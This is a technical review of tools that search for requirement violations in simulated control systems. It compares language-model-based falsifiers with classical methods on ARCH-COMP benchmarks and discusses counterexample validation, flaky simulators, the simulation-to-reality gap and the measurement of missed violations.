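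For an "if ... then" requirement, the critical time also shows which half the language model should work on. If the engine speed peaks at 4,500 in a test of AT6a, the score comes from the engine half, and the critical time is the moment of that peak. The next input should reduce the throttle at that moment.

### Results on the benchmarks

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested 21 requirements from five ARCH-COMP models under Instance 1, with ten runs each. They used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini at a high reasoning setting, which lets the model reason at length before it answers. To save money, they allowed 100 simulations per run, compared with 1,500 in the competition. They ranked LLM-Falsifier against the 2025 entrants, first by falsification rate and then by mean number of simulations.

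LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 of the 21 requirements, including two ties. On six of them, including AT1, its first simulation was a counterexample in every run. An optimiser that works only from numbers has no information to guide its first simulation, so it could do this only by luck.

LLM-Falsifier's closest rival was FReaK, which fits a linear surrogate to the simulations and computes the least robust behaviour of that surrogate. FReaK was the best 2025 tool on 20 of the 21 requirements and succeeded in all ten trials on each of those 20. LLM-Falsifier succeeded in all ten trials on 15 requirements and never succeeded on four. It was often faster than FReaK but less dependable. The ranking also predates CRLFal's entry. LLM-Falsifier had ranked first on CC5, a requirement on the gaps between the five cars, with an average of 17.1 simulations. In 2026 CRLFal needed an average of 4.5,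 although under the fixed input format.

The contrast with unguided search is sharpest on AT1. Uniform random sampling found no violation in ten trials of 1,500 simulations each, while LLM-Falsifier needed only one simulation per trial. If five of the ten numbers had to fall in the best tenth of their range, only one random draw in 100,000 would succeed. A language model can skip this search by reasoning about the inputs. The open model gpt-oss-20b produced this reasoning before its first proposal: "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

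However, random sampling is a weak baseline for this requirement. The ten-dimensional box has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners, and full throttle with no braking is one of them. A simple program that tried every corner would certainly find the violation within the competition's budget. The language model's advantage is trying the right corner first, which matters a great deal if a simulation takes an hour but very little if it takes a second.

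### What the names contribute

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested which parts of the prompt matter by starting with a bare version and adding information in three steps. The bare prompt contains numbered inputs and past scores, but no names or formula. They used a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, at a low reasoning setting. Each cell below gives the number of successful runs out of ten, followed by the mean number of simulations in those runs.

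| Requirement | Scores only | Names and formula added | Output values added | Critical time added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (speed limit) | 9; 25.2 | 10; 1.4 | 10; 1.4 | 10; 1.2 |
| AT6b (engine and speed) | 5; 60.2 | 9; 50.7 | 10; 14.2 | 10; 9.3 |
| CC3 (gaps between cars) | 10; 14.7 | 10; 1.0 | 10; 1.0 | 10; 1.0 |
| CC5 (gaps between cars) | 10; 12.0 | 5; 59.0 | 4; 49.5 | 7; 29.0 |
| NNx (neural magnet controller) | 10; 1.0 | 10; 1.0 | 10; 1.0 | 10; 1.0 |

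Names and the formula account for almost all of the gain on AT1. On AT6b they help much less, and most of the gain comes from the output values. This makes sense because how to make a car go fast is common knowledge, but the throttle setting that reaches a speed of 50 within eight seconds while keeping the engine below 3,000 rpm has to be found by trial. The critical time brings a further, smaller gain.

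Even with bare numbers, gpt-5-nano violated AT1 in nine runs out of ten, with at most 100 simulations per run, while random sampling failed with 15,000 simulations in total. So part of the success does not depend on names. The language model may use the scores well, or it may tend to try values at the ends of the ranges.

Adding information to the prompt can also make results worse. On CC5, gpt-5-nano did best when the prompt contained only numbers, and it failed in half the runs when the prompt also included the formula. The formula nests a condition on one pair of cars and a condition on another pair inside two time operators, and a weak model may draw a wrong conclusion from it and keep choosing inputs on that basis. The stronger gpt-5-mini succeeded in all ten runs with the full prompt.

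The choice of model matters most on the hard requirements. With the full prompt, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-5-nano and gpt-5-mini all violated AT1 almost at once. On CCx, which requires all four gaps between the five cars to stay above 7.5, they succeeded in zero, one and ten runs respectively. Only gpt-5-mini ran at the high reasoning setting, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the model from that of the setting. All three are small models from 2025, and stronger models may not fail in the ways described below.

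### Where the search fails

With gpt-5-mini, LLM-Falsifier never found a violation of AT51 or AT54, which forbid the car from leaving first and fourth gear, respectively, within 2.5 seconds of entering it. With gpt-oss-20b, it found a violation of AT54 in one run out of ten, after four simulations. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute the failures to the robustness score, which stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 because gears are whole numbers. An input that almost causes an early gear change can therefore score the same as one that comes nowhere near causing one.

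A flat score cannot be the whole explanation, because the matching requirements for second and third gear have it too, and LLM-Falsifier violated those after 1.3 and 2.3 simulations on average. Violations of those two requirements are common, and random sampling also found them in every trial, after 4.1 and 18.6 simulations. For first and fourth gear, random sampling succeeded in only one and three trials, after more than 900 simulations on average. A flat score matters little when a few guesses are enough, but a long search needs a score that shows which inputs are closer to a violation. FReaK violated both of the difficult gear requirements in every trial, after fewer than ten simulations on average, so a budget of 100 simulations was ample for a tool that models the car's dynamics.

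LLM-Falsifier did worse on the neural magnet controller, where random sampling beat it. The input is the magnet's reference position. The requirement, NN, is that whenever the magnet is outside a set tolerance of the reference, it must return within two seconds and then stay within the tolerance for one second. LLM-Falsifier found a violation in one of ten runs, at the 97th simulation. Random sampling found one in all ten of its runs, after 38.6 simulations on average. At that rate, about nine in ten random runs would succeed within 100 simulations, so LLM-Falsifier's smaller budget does not explain the gap.

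LLM-Falsifier found no violation of NNβ, a variant that is harder to violate because it allows the controller a wider tolerance. It also found none for the steam condenser, where random sampling failed as well.

A language model can infer from the names "reference" and "position" what the signals are, but not which sequence of references will keep the magnet from settling. More throttle makes nearly every car go faster, but the magnet's behavior depends on how one trained network responds to one physical system, and there is no common knowledge about that. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also found the method weaker where the signal names reveal little about cause and effect. This is a serious limit for AI-enabled systems, because the signal names may give no hint of where a trained controller's faults lie.

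The third magnet requirement, NNx, seems to contradict this. It keeps the reference between 1.95 and 2.05, and requires the magnet to rise above 3.2 within the first second and then settle near 2. Under Instance 1, random sampling found no violation in 15,000 simulations, while LLM-Falsifier found one on the first simulation of every run. But gpt-5-nano with bare numbers also found one on the first simulation of every run, before it had seen a name, a formula or a score, so knowledge of magnets cannot explain its success. Perhaps the language model's default guess, such as the same round number at every control point, violates NNx, and random sampling almost never draws such a regular signal. One simulation with a constant reference of 2 would test this.

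### Whether the models have seen the benchmarks

A language model's training data could include AT1, and perhaps an input that violates it, because the ARCH-COMP benchmarks are public. The transmission requirements date from around 2015, and the competition's reports since 2017 are online. Its public archive holds models and validation results, and participants submit their violating inputs.

It is unclear whether this explains any of the success. The ablation cannot settle the question, because the names that let a model reason about a car would also let it recall a benchmark. The failures are evidence against simple recall, since the magnet controller is as public as the transmission. gpt-oss-20b's reasoning for AT1 is also what one would expect from a model that had never seen the benchmark, but the main results come from a different model.

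Changing the benchmark would give better evidence. Researchers could reverse the throttle scale, so that 0 means full throttle, and say so in the prompt. A language model would adjust its answer if it were reasoning, but would propose 100 if it were recalling the old answer. The competition's five automatically generated models offer another check, because their outputs have names such as "b1" and "b2" that give no hint of cause and effect.

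### GLLMPro in the 2026 competition

GLLMPro, by Ali Kaya and Ivan Porres of Åbo Akademi University in Finland, was the first language-model tool to enter the falsification category under the full budget of 1,500 simulations. According to Khandait and colleagues, the tool gives GPT-5 (at a low reasoning setting) the requirement, the original signal names and the scores of earlier tests. GPT-5 returns up to eight inputs at a time, each with a short rationale and a note of which earlier test it builds on. After a run, the developers can use these notes to see whether the search explored new regions or refined old ones.

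A guard checks each proposed input before the simulation and discards it if it is malformed, outside the permitted ranges or identical to one already tried. Discarded proposals do not count towards the budget, though they still take time and money.

The two tools used different input formats, so each needs its own random baseline. The cells again give successes out of ten and the mean number of simulations.

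| Requirement | LLM-Falsifier, Instance 1 | Random, Instance 1 | GLLMPro, Instance 2 | Random, Instance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 10; 1.0 | 0 | 10; 1 | 0 |
| AT54 | 0 | 3; 932.0 | 10; 161 | 10; 47.9 |
| AT6a | 10; 3.3 | 10; 74.4 | 10; 30.7 | 10; 156.6 |
| CC5 | 10; 17.1 | 10; 28.5 | 7; 250.9 | 10; 37.4 |
| NN | 1; 97.0 | 10; 38.6 | 10; 158.2 | 10; 277.2 |
| NNβ | 0 | 0 | 10; 170.1 | 4; 357.8 |
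| NNx | 10; 1.0 | 0 | no entry | 8; 457.1 |

GLLMPro did better than random sampling on the neural magnet controller, and it was the only 2026 entrant to violate NNβ in all ten trials. So a language model can find faults in a neural controller, given enough simulations. GLLMPro's median on NN was 113 simulations, so at least half of its trials would have failed under LLM-Falsifier's limit of 100. Its entry did not include results for NNx or the steam condenser.

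GLLMPro had its best result on the pacemaker, where a language model replaced the engineer's hint. It found a violation of the requirement after 4.8 simulations on average, compared with 129.7 for ATheNA, whose developers had written a hint by hand.

GLLMPro's weak results are consistent with the ablation. It gives the model scores but not output values or critical times, so its prompt resembles the second column of the ablation table. On the combined engine-and-speed requirement AT6abc, it needed about 350 simulations, more than twice as many as random sampling, while LLM-Falsifier, which includes that feedback, needed 3.1. The missing feedback is only a likely cause, because the input formats, models and reasoning settings also differ.

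### Time and money

A search that uses fewer simulations can still take longer. On the transmission model, one iteration of LLM-Falsifier took 4.4 seconds with gpt-oss-20b, 10.9 with gpt-5-nano and 81.8 with gpt-5-mini, which was used for the main results. At 81.8 seconds per iteration, a failed run of 100 simulations takes over two hours, and the 20 failed runs on AT51 and AT54 take about 45 hours in total.

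On AT6a, whether LLM-Falsifier is faster than random sampling depends on how long each simulation takes. LLM-Falsifier needed 3.3 iterations, or about 270 seconds, while random sampling needed 74.4 simulations. Random sampling would therefore finish first if each simulation took less than about 3.6 seconds. If each took an hour, LLM-Falsifier would save about three days.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues put the cost of their evaluation at around $100 in language model fees. That is little compared with the cost of an engineer's time, but classical optimisers have no such fees, and the fees add up with every controller an engineer retests. The researchers suggest a hybrid in which a language model explores and a numerical optimiser refines. The benchmark results support a simple version of this, in which a language model proposes the first few inputs and another method takes over if none of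 them works.

### Newer designs

Recent work tries to fix the weaknesses that these two tools share. One is that a language model can get stuck proposing near-copies of the same input. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) addresses this for driving scenarios. A cheap "Student" model writes ten scenarios at a time, in which other cars move around the car under test. A stronger "Teacher" model gives the Student a new strategy only when recent collision rates and times to collision stop improving. Gaaloul also leads the FAICYS project.

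Teach-to-Crash reached a collision hit rate of 90.8% in a driving simulator. PAFOT, a genetic search over the same kind of scenarios, reached 79.1%, and ChatScene, which uses a language model without feedback from the simulator, reached 64.0%. PAFOT found more collisions per simulated hour than Teach-to-Crash, 179 against 136, but its results varied much more between runs. Ghazal and colleagues tested on a single highway map. They also did not compare their pair of models with one strong model doing the whole job, so it is unclear whether a separate Teacher helps.

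*FaultGene* (2026) describes a similar loop that adds sensor and computing faults to driving scenarios. Feedback from each execution made its tests more valid and more likely to run than tests a language model wrote in one attempt.

Other researchers give the language model more than signal names. *Using Large Language Models for Black-Box Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) uses the description files and functional specifications of packaged simulations whose inner workings are hidden. In *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026), one agent proposes logic flaws in the open-source drone systems PX4 and ArduPilot, and another writes tests to check for them in a simulator. Reading code suits a conventional autopilot, but a neural controller's behaviour is encoded in its weights, which contain no readable logic of that kind.

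For such controllers, better numerical search may help more. *SemanticOpt* (2025) describes language models fine-tuned on records of Bayesian optimisation, a surrogate's predictions and a description of the problem. The resulting optimiser improved on its base model over repeated steps. It is a general method for black-box problems, and the magnet controller would be a good test of it because LLM-Falsifier gained so little from names there.

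## Whether a reported violation is real

A false alarm makes an engineer look for a fault that does not exist, regardless of how the tool chooses its inputs. False alarms arise at four levels, and each needs its own check.

| Level | What has gone wrong | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The input lies outside the permitted ranges | Comparing the input with the ranges |
| Verdict | The behaviour satisfies the requirement after all | Replaying the input on the full model and scoring it again |
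| Simulation | The model violates the requirement, but the physical system would not | A test on the physical system or a more faithful simulator |
| Relevance | The violation is genuine, but it depends on a situation the system need not handle | An engineer's judgement |

AT1 sets a speed limit of 120. A counterexample with a brake value of 400 has an invalid input, because the range ends at 325. If a tool reports a top speed of 120.2 but a replay gives 119.9, the verdict was wrong. If the model overstates the engine's power and the real car never passes 115, the simulation is at fault. The earlier example of a driver pressing both pedals to the floor is of doubtful relevance.

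### What the competition's validator checks

ARCH-COMP's falsification category has replayed submitted counterexamples since 2021. For each trial, a team submits the initial conditions, the input signal, its own verdict and, if available, a robustness value. A validation program checks that the input stays within the allowed ranges, the verdict is correct, and the robustness value agrees with the verdict. Khandait and colleagues say this step is meant to catch technical and human errors, and that they have seen no sign of cheating.

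The teams use different computers and different versions of Matlab and Simulink, so a replay also tests whether a violation still occurs on a different platform. Most do, and on the transmission model the 2026 validator confirmed every violation that ARIsTEO, ATheNA, CRLFal, ForeSee and GLLMPro reported. The unconfirmed results come mainly from other models and tools, and only some have a known cause.

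### Behaviour between samples

FalCAuN is the clearest example of a tool that gives wrong verdicts. Under Instance 1, it reported violations of CC4, a requirement on the last two of the five cars, in all ten trials, but the validator did not confirm all of these violations. No other tool reported violations of CC4 in more than eight trials.

The formula always[0,65] eventually[0,30] always[0,5] (gap ≥ 8) means that from any moment in the first 65 seconds, a five-second stretch with a gap of at least 8 must begin within the next 30 seconds. FalCAuN interprets STL in discrete time. It checks the signals only at sample points, which are five seconds apart for this model, and treats them as a string of symbols.

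Suppose the gap is at least 8 from second 41 to second 49 and smaller at all other times. At second 20, the car has this eight-second stretch ahead of it, which is longer than the five seconds that "always[0,5]" requires. But the only sample in the stretch is at second 45, and the gap is below 8 at the samples on either side, at seconds 40 and 50. At this step size, "always[0,5]" covers two neighbouring samples, and no two neighbours both pass. The discrete reading therefore gives a violation at second 20, but the continuous reading does not.

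Sampling can also hide a violation when a signal crosses a limit and returns between two samples. Roop and colleagues add that the meaning of a phrase such as "within 80 milliseconds" depends on the sampling rate. Their guarantee that the two readings agree does not apply here, because the gap between two moving cars changes between samples.

FalCAuN's current version tracks the highest and lowest values between control points. This removes the problem for formulas without nested time operators, such as AT1, but not for CC4, which nests three. A shorter step would help, but the developer had already chosen the shortest one the model checker could handle. The competition's own models use a sample step of 0.01 seconds, so a replay isn't strictly continuous either, but it has 500 steps for each of FalCAuN's.

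### A rounded throttle and other unconfirmed results

ARIsTEO appeared to break the input rules on AFC27, a requirement for an engine's fuel controller. The throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees, and the validator found values of exactly 61.2. The real test inputs were just under the limit, but exporting them to a text file rounded them up to 61.2. The rounding mattered because the range for the engine's power mode begins at 61.2, and a different requirement applies there.

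Khandait and colleagues conclude that both the team and the validator were right. They had limited the number of digits to keep the files small. A better format would store the control points instead of the whole signal. Under Instance 2, an input to this model is defined by ten throttle values and one engine speed, so eleven numbers at full precision would be enough to rebuild the signal.

Part-X, an algorithm in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox that also estimates how much of the input space violates a requirement, reported violations of AFC27 and AFC29, another fuel-control requirement, in all ten trials of each. The validator confirmed none of them, and nobody has published an explanation. Both requirements can be violated, since the validator confirmed all ten counterexamples to each from ForeSee, GLLMPro and the other algorithm that Ψ-TaLiRo entered. The fault may lie in Part-X's inputs or only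 in its files. The validator did confirm nine of Part-X's ten reported violations of CC3, a requirement for the five cars.

For AI-enabled systems, the most important gap concerns the neural magnet controller. The validator did not confirm the violations that ARIsTEO and ATheNA reported for it, again without a published reason. Uniform random sampling also has no validated count on the main requirement, NN, so its ten successes out of ten are unconfirmed. Those successes had made LLM-Falsifier's single success look poor. All ten of ForeSee's counterexamples and all ten of Ψ-TaLiRo's passed the replay under both input formats, so the controller does break the requirement.

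According to the 2026 report, the F-16 ground-collision model and the five automatically generated models had no working validator. A year earlier, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) had listed the five generated models as newly supported. The organisers also plan to check the validator for bugs. A missing confirmation is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the tool was wrong.

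### Violations that exist only in a surrogate

Tools that search a fast approximate model, or surrogate, can produce many wrong verdicts. In AT1, the near miss described earlier reached 119.6 within the time limit, so its true robustness is +0.4. A surrogate that overestimates speed by half a unit would predict 120.1, a robustness of −0.1, and wrongly report a violation. Even full throttle exceeds the speed limit by only 0.2, so a small surrogate error can be larger than the whole margin of violation.

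Because ARIsTEO checks every predicted violation on the original model, no violation that exists only in the surrogate can get through.

Checking predicted violations requires extra full simulations. If one predicted violation in five is genuine, the tool needs about five full simulations for each confirmed counterexample, or about ten hours at two hours per simulation. The check also does not cover inputs that the surrogate wrongly predicts to be safe.

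### Simulators that give different answers to the same input

Replaying a reported violation shows whether it is real only if the same input always produces the same behaviour. Driving simulators often don't meet this condition. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin examined two widely used open-source simulators, CARLA and MetaDrive, and found that 43.6% of benchmark scenarios were flaky, meaning that repeated runs of the same test can give different results.

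The earlier *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports much lower flakiness, at 1% to 5% depending on how a failed test is defined, and excludes the flaky tests from its dataset. Because the scenarios and definitions differ, the figures do not show that flakiness has grown, but they do mean a user cannot assume it is rare.

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) traces much of the variation between runs in the CARLA driving simulator to collisions and to the load on the computer. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) names physics calculations, image rendering and programs that run at the same time as further causes.

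The same paper also describes an elevator system in a deterministic simulator, where the randomness comes instead from the controller, which uses a genetic algorithm to assign the lifts. If such a controller breaks a requirement in one run out of ten, passengers will encounter the fault too, whereas they may never encounter a violation that depends on the simulator's timing. Rerunning the test reveals the variation in both cases, but not its source.

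A search makes the problem worse because it stops at the first negative score. Suppose the system is safe, but simulator noise pushes one run in a thousand over the limit. A tool with a budget of 1,500 simulations would then report a violation in about 78% of trials, since 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78. Replaying each reported violation once would expose nearly all of these false alarms.

Replaying a test can wrongly reject a violation that is real but intermittent. If an input causes a failure in 80% of runs, five runs in a row will all fail only about a third of the time, so a rule that requires five failures out of five would usually reject the violation. The share of reruns that fail is more informative than a yes or no. Reruns also take time, so Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained classifiers to recognise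 flaky tests from only a few runs.

### When two simulators disagree

One way to look for errors in a simulation is to repeat the test in another simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) applies this method to three neural networks that keep a car in its lane. The networks had trained on images from BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, the three simulators in the study. None of the networks failed in any simulator on 16 ordinary roads, each driven ten times.

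The search then varied the bends and lengths of the road until the car strayed more than 2.2 metres from the centre of its lane. The researchers reran a sample of these failures five times each in every simulator the search had not used. They counted a failure as valid only if it occurred in every rerun.

On average, 47% of the failures found by searching in one simulator were valid, meaning that they recurred in two others. For TCP, a network that also receives a planned path, the share was below 25% whichever simulator the search used. When the search ran each road in two simulators at once and favoured roads on which they agreed, the average rose to 70%. These failures had to recur in only one further simulator, however, so the comparison overstates the benefit of using two simulators in the search.

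The best pair of simulators also depended on the network. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for DAVE-2, a convolutional network, but only 25% for TCP. An engineer could not have picked the best pair for one network from the results on another.

Validating more than 6,000 failures took a little over 25 hours, compared with about 1,395 hours for all the searches. Running time is therefore a poor reason to leave out this kind of check, although these hours don't include the work of setting up a second simulator.

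When simulators disagree, at least one of them is wrong about the real car, but the disagreement does not show which. A failure that appears in every simulator may not be real either. Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators indicates a true defect, but two of the three, Udacity and Donkey, use the Unity engine and treat the car as a rigid body, so they may share the same errors.

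Agreement rates between simulators can also mislead. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both a fast, simplified simulator and a slow, detailed one. The pass-or-fail results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for the driving system Autoware Mini and in 62.3% for FrenetiX. But nearly all the matches were passes. Both simulators showed a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, so the agreement rate is little help in judging whether a reported failure can be trusted. *SimFusion* reran failures from the fast simulator in the detailed one before counting them.

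### From the simulator to the real car

A physical test gives the most direct evidence of simulation errors. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) built a small car with a camera and a depth sensor, along with a digital twin of the car and its tracks. They tested a neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands, and a modular driving system that detects obstacles with the depth sensor and plans a path around them.

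Each system ran in four settings: entirely in simulation, on the real car with simulated sensor data, on the real car with virtual objects drawn into its real sensor data (mixed reality), and entirely in the real world. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. The table shows failed runs out of all runs.

| System and track | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real world |
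|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, obstacles on straights | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Neural, obstacles at a bend | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Neural, unfamiliar room | 0/3 | not tested | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Modular, obstacles on straights | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Modular, obstacles at a bend | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 | 4/8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0/3 | not tested | 0/3 | 0/3 |

The neural system's result at the bend is a false alarm, because the system failed in every simulated run but in no real one. Replaying the test in the simulator would have confirmed the violation each time, because the simulator was consistently wrong.

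The other settings help locate the error. The neural system still failed when the real car did the driving and only the images were simulated, but the failures disappeared with real images. The network had been trained on real camera recordings, so the simulated images probably caused the failures. The simulated car also turned left much too tightly, with a turning radius 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres, but this does not explain the failures that occurred with the real car.

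In the unfamiliar room, the simulator had the opposite error. The network drove well in simulation but failed in all three real runs. The simulator can therefore cause false alarms on one track and miss failures on another, so a single correction for optimism or pessimism would not fix both.

These numbers are small and come from one indoor car, so they cannot establish a general false-alarm rate. They also concern perception more than control. The competition's magnet controller receives a position and a reference value, not camera images, so unrealistic images cannot mislead it, but errors in the model of the magnet's motion still could.

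Mixed-reality testing reproduced the real failure count in every row, which makes it a promising check before a full physical test. It requires the physical car and, in this experiment, a motion-tracking system in the room, so an engineer would use it on a few selected counterexamples rather than in a search with hundreds of runs.

Whether a simulator is good enough depends on the claim being tested. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, describe simulators that work well for planning and control but not for perception, sensor effects or hardware timing. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies of how simulation differs from reality. Only 61 reported measurements from more than one of four areas: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. The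 survey warns that realistic content does not by itself establish that simulated and physical tests reach the same verdict. For example, a simulation with a photorealistic street may still be wrong about whether the car stops in time.

### Genuine violations that nobody would fix

A counterexample can pass every technical check and still be useless. For example, a violation that occurs only when the driver presses the accelerator and brake together is correct under the competition's rules, but whether it matters depends on whether the carmaker expects drivers to do that.

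The pacemaker's minimum of eight paces in ten seconds raises a similar question. At the lowest setting, paces are 1.2 seconds apart. If the first pace comes after one full interval, the eighth comes at 9.6 seconds, so a total delay of more than 0.4 seconds would break the requirement. An engineer who sees such a counterexample might repair the controller or decide that the requirement is too strict for the lowest settings.

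Thresholds can have the same effect. In Sorokin and colleagues' emergency-braking tests for SimFusion, a car fails if it comes within one metre of a pedestrian while still moving. A car that slowly rolls to a stop 90 centimetres away therefore fails, as does one that hits the pedestrian at speed.

Once an engineer has made the judgement, a program can apply it. The lane-keeping search, for example, discards roads that cross themselves or bend too sharply. For the transmission, an engineer could forbid inputs that combine heavy throttle with heavy braking, and the range check would then reject them automatically. But such a rule could also remove real hazards, because drivers sometimes press the wrong pedal, or both, in a panic. Labelling these counterexamples and ranking them low is safer than excluding them from the search.

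### What "accurate" has to specify

If the simulator is deterministic and inputs are recorded at full precision, a range check and a replay eliminate false alarms caused by invalid inputs or wrong verdicts, apart from errors in the checker itself. If the simulator is flaky, repeated replays can only estimate how often the violation occurs. Replays in the same simulator cannot correct a wrong model of the physical system or show that a scenario matters.

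The same counterexamples can therefore be accurate at one level and wrong at the next. The neural driving system's failures at the bend would all recur when replayed in the simulator, but none would recur on the real car. A tool that runs the full model and checks its inputs is almost automatically accurate at the verdict level, so that accuracy is weak evidence of how good the tool is. The "Accurate Detection" on the FAICYS poster would be a much stronger claim if it meant that violations recur on physical hardware, and testing it would require a physical system as well as a simulator.

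## How missed violations are measured

A trial that reports no violation leaves nothing to replay, so counting misses takes knowledge from outside the trial.

### What counts as a miss

In each trial, a tool tests one requirement on one model with a fixed budget of simulations. The trial is a miss if the tool uses up its budget without finding a violation, even though at least one input signal that its parameterisation can produce violates the requirement.

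*Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) defines the falsification rate as K/N, where N is the number of equal-sized samples and K is the number of those samples that contain a violating test. If the set of signals contains a violation, the false-negative rate is (N − K)/N. A falsification rate of 0/10 can therefore mean either that all ten samples missed a violation or that there was none to find.

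The rate also doesn't measure how many different violations a tool finds. Tools in the competition stop at the first counterexample, so a requirement that fails in two unrelated ways counts as falsified once a tool finds the easier one. For this reason, *Learning test generators* scores the diversity of the violating tests separately.

A tool that misses a violation with one simulation budget may find it with a larger one, and budgets differ even within the competition. CRLFal stopped after 100 simulations. ConBO-LS, the Bayesian optimisation method that Ψ-TaLiRo entered, runs 1,500 simulations for all of a model's requirements together, so the ten transmission requirements share a budget that other tools may use for each one.

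The parameterisation matters just as much. On AT51, which forbids the car from leaving first gear too early, ARIsTEO and ConBO-LS never found a violation under Instance 1 and always found one under Instance 2. Under Instance 1 the tools chose their own signals, and very few of these, or none, may have violated the requirement. If none did, the tools were right to report no violation in their twenty trials, even though other signals can make the car break the requirement.

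### Another tool's counterexample

*Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) points out that no algorithm can determine exactly the lowest robustness over all of a system's behaviours in every case. Violations therefore have to be identified case by case, most easily by using those that another tool has found.

The clearest example with a neural controller is NNx, a requirement for the hovering magnet. Under Instance 2, an input consists of three constant reference values between 1.95 and 2.05, so every tool searches the same three-dimensional box. ConBO-LS found a violation in all ten trials, and the validator confirmed all ten. ForeSee found none in its ten trials, so all ten were misses, while uniform random sampling missed in only two.

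This method depends on which tools enter, because it reveals a missed violation only if another tool finds one. The requirement AFC33 limits the error in an engine's air-fuel ratio when the engine is in power mode. Uniform random sampling, ARIsTEO, ATheNA and ConBO-LS all failed to violate it in ten trials each. Only FlexiFal and ForeSee found violations. They did so in every trial, and the validator confirmed their results.

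ForeSee found a violation on AFC33 with one simulation per trial, while random sampling found none in 15,000. ForeSee's first input may have been an unusually regular signal that random sampling almost never produces, or its set-up may have differed in a way that the validator does not check. A counterexample taken from another tool is unreliable evidence of a missed violation if validation overlooks such differences.

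Borrowing also makes false-negative rates look too low, because a violation that every tool misses never enters the count.

### Models built to contain a violation

A benchmark designer can avoid this dependence by building a model that is meant to fail. FalBenchGen automates this by training a model on input and output signals that satisfy an STL formula, which the designer can use to specify behaviour that will break the benchmark's requirement. Its models in the competition, SB1 to SB5, are LSTMs, a type of recurrent neural network. According to *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), each was trained on a synthetic dataset designed for a specific safety property.

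The inputs are simple enough to describe with four or eight numbers. Each model takes one or two signals between 0 and 1, which may change at most every six seconds during a 24-second run. The table shows the number of successful trials out of ten in 2025, as reported by Khandait and colleagues.

| Model | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | FlexiFal | ForeSee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| SB3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
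| SB4 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| SB5 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 2 |

ATheNA's four successes on SB1 prove that a violation exists, so all twenty trials by ARIsTEO and ForeSee were misses. FlexiFal's results understate how often it would miss violations under the competition's limit of 1,500 simulations. On SB1, SB4 and SB5, its successful trials took between 4,000 and 7,000 simulations on average, and the medians show that at least half of them exceeded that limit.

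No tool found a violation of SB2 in 2025 or 2026. The output violates SB2 if it is at 90 or below at some moment in the first 18 seconds and then stays at 50 or above for the next six. The violation the designers intended may be very hard to find, or it may have disappeared in training, because a trained network only approximates the signals it learned from. The competition reports give no violating input for SB2, and without one, the trials that found no violation cannot be counted as misses. The designers could settle this by storing one violating input per model and publishing it after the competition.

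The SB results also lack a random baseline, so they don't show whether a tool that misses SB1 failed on a hard problem or on one that random sampling would solve.

### Proof by reachability analysis

For some small systems, reachability analysis can prove that no violation exists. A reachability tool computes a set that is certain to contain every state the system can reach from a whole region of starting states, instead of simulating one starting state at a time. The set usually also includes states the system can't reach, because the tool encloses complicated shapes in simpler ones. If the set contains no forbidden states, the system is safe, and a falsification tool that finds no violation has missed nothing. If the set does contain forbidden states, there may be a real violation, or the system may be unable to reach those states.

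*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers a separate category of the competition, in which five such tools analysed 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. One of the tools, CORA, proved 14 of its 23 cases safe, found violations in seven and could not decide two. To prove safety for a pole balanced on a cart, it had to use a smaller region of starting states.

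CORA looks for violations by simulating random runs. It then analyses any violating run again with reachability methods, because an ordinary simulation gives no guarantee against numerical error. This makes the violation more certain than a replay would. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) states that CORA still works this way and that the 2026 edition kept the same 12 benchmarks.

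The seven violations are so easy to find that testing tools on them would reveal few misses. Five concern an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and another tool, CROWN-Reach, found all five by random simulation. The other two concern a simple airplane model and a double pendulum, and JuliaReach found both by starting from the highest permitted value in every dimension. A falsification tool that tries extreme values early would find these two immediately.

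Researchers could use reachability tools to create harder tests for falsification tools. CROWN-Reach proved one double-pendulum controller safe by dividing its region of starting states into 225 pieces and checking each. A researcher could divide the violating controller's region in the same way, then discard violating pieces until only a small part of the remaining region violates the requirement. If a falsification tool found no violation in that system, it would certainly have missed one, and the researcher would know roughly how small the violating part was.

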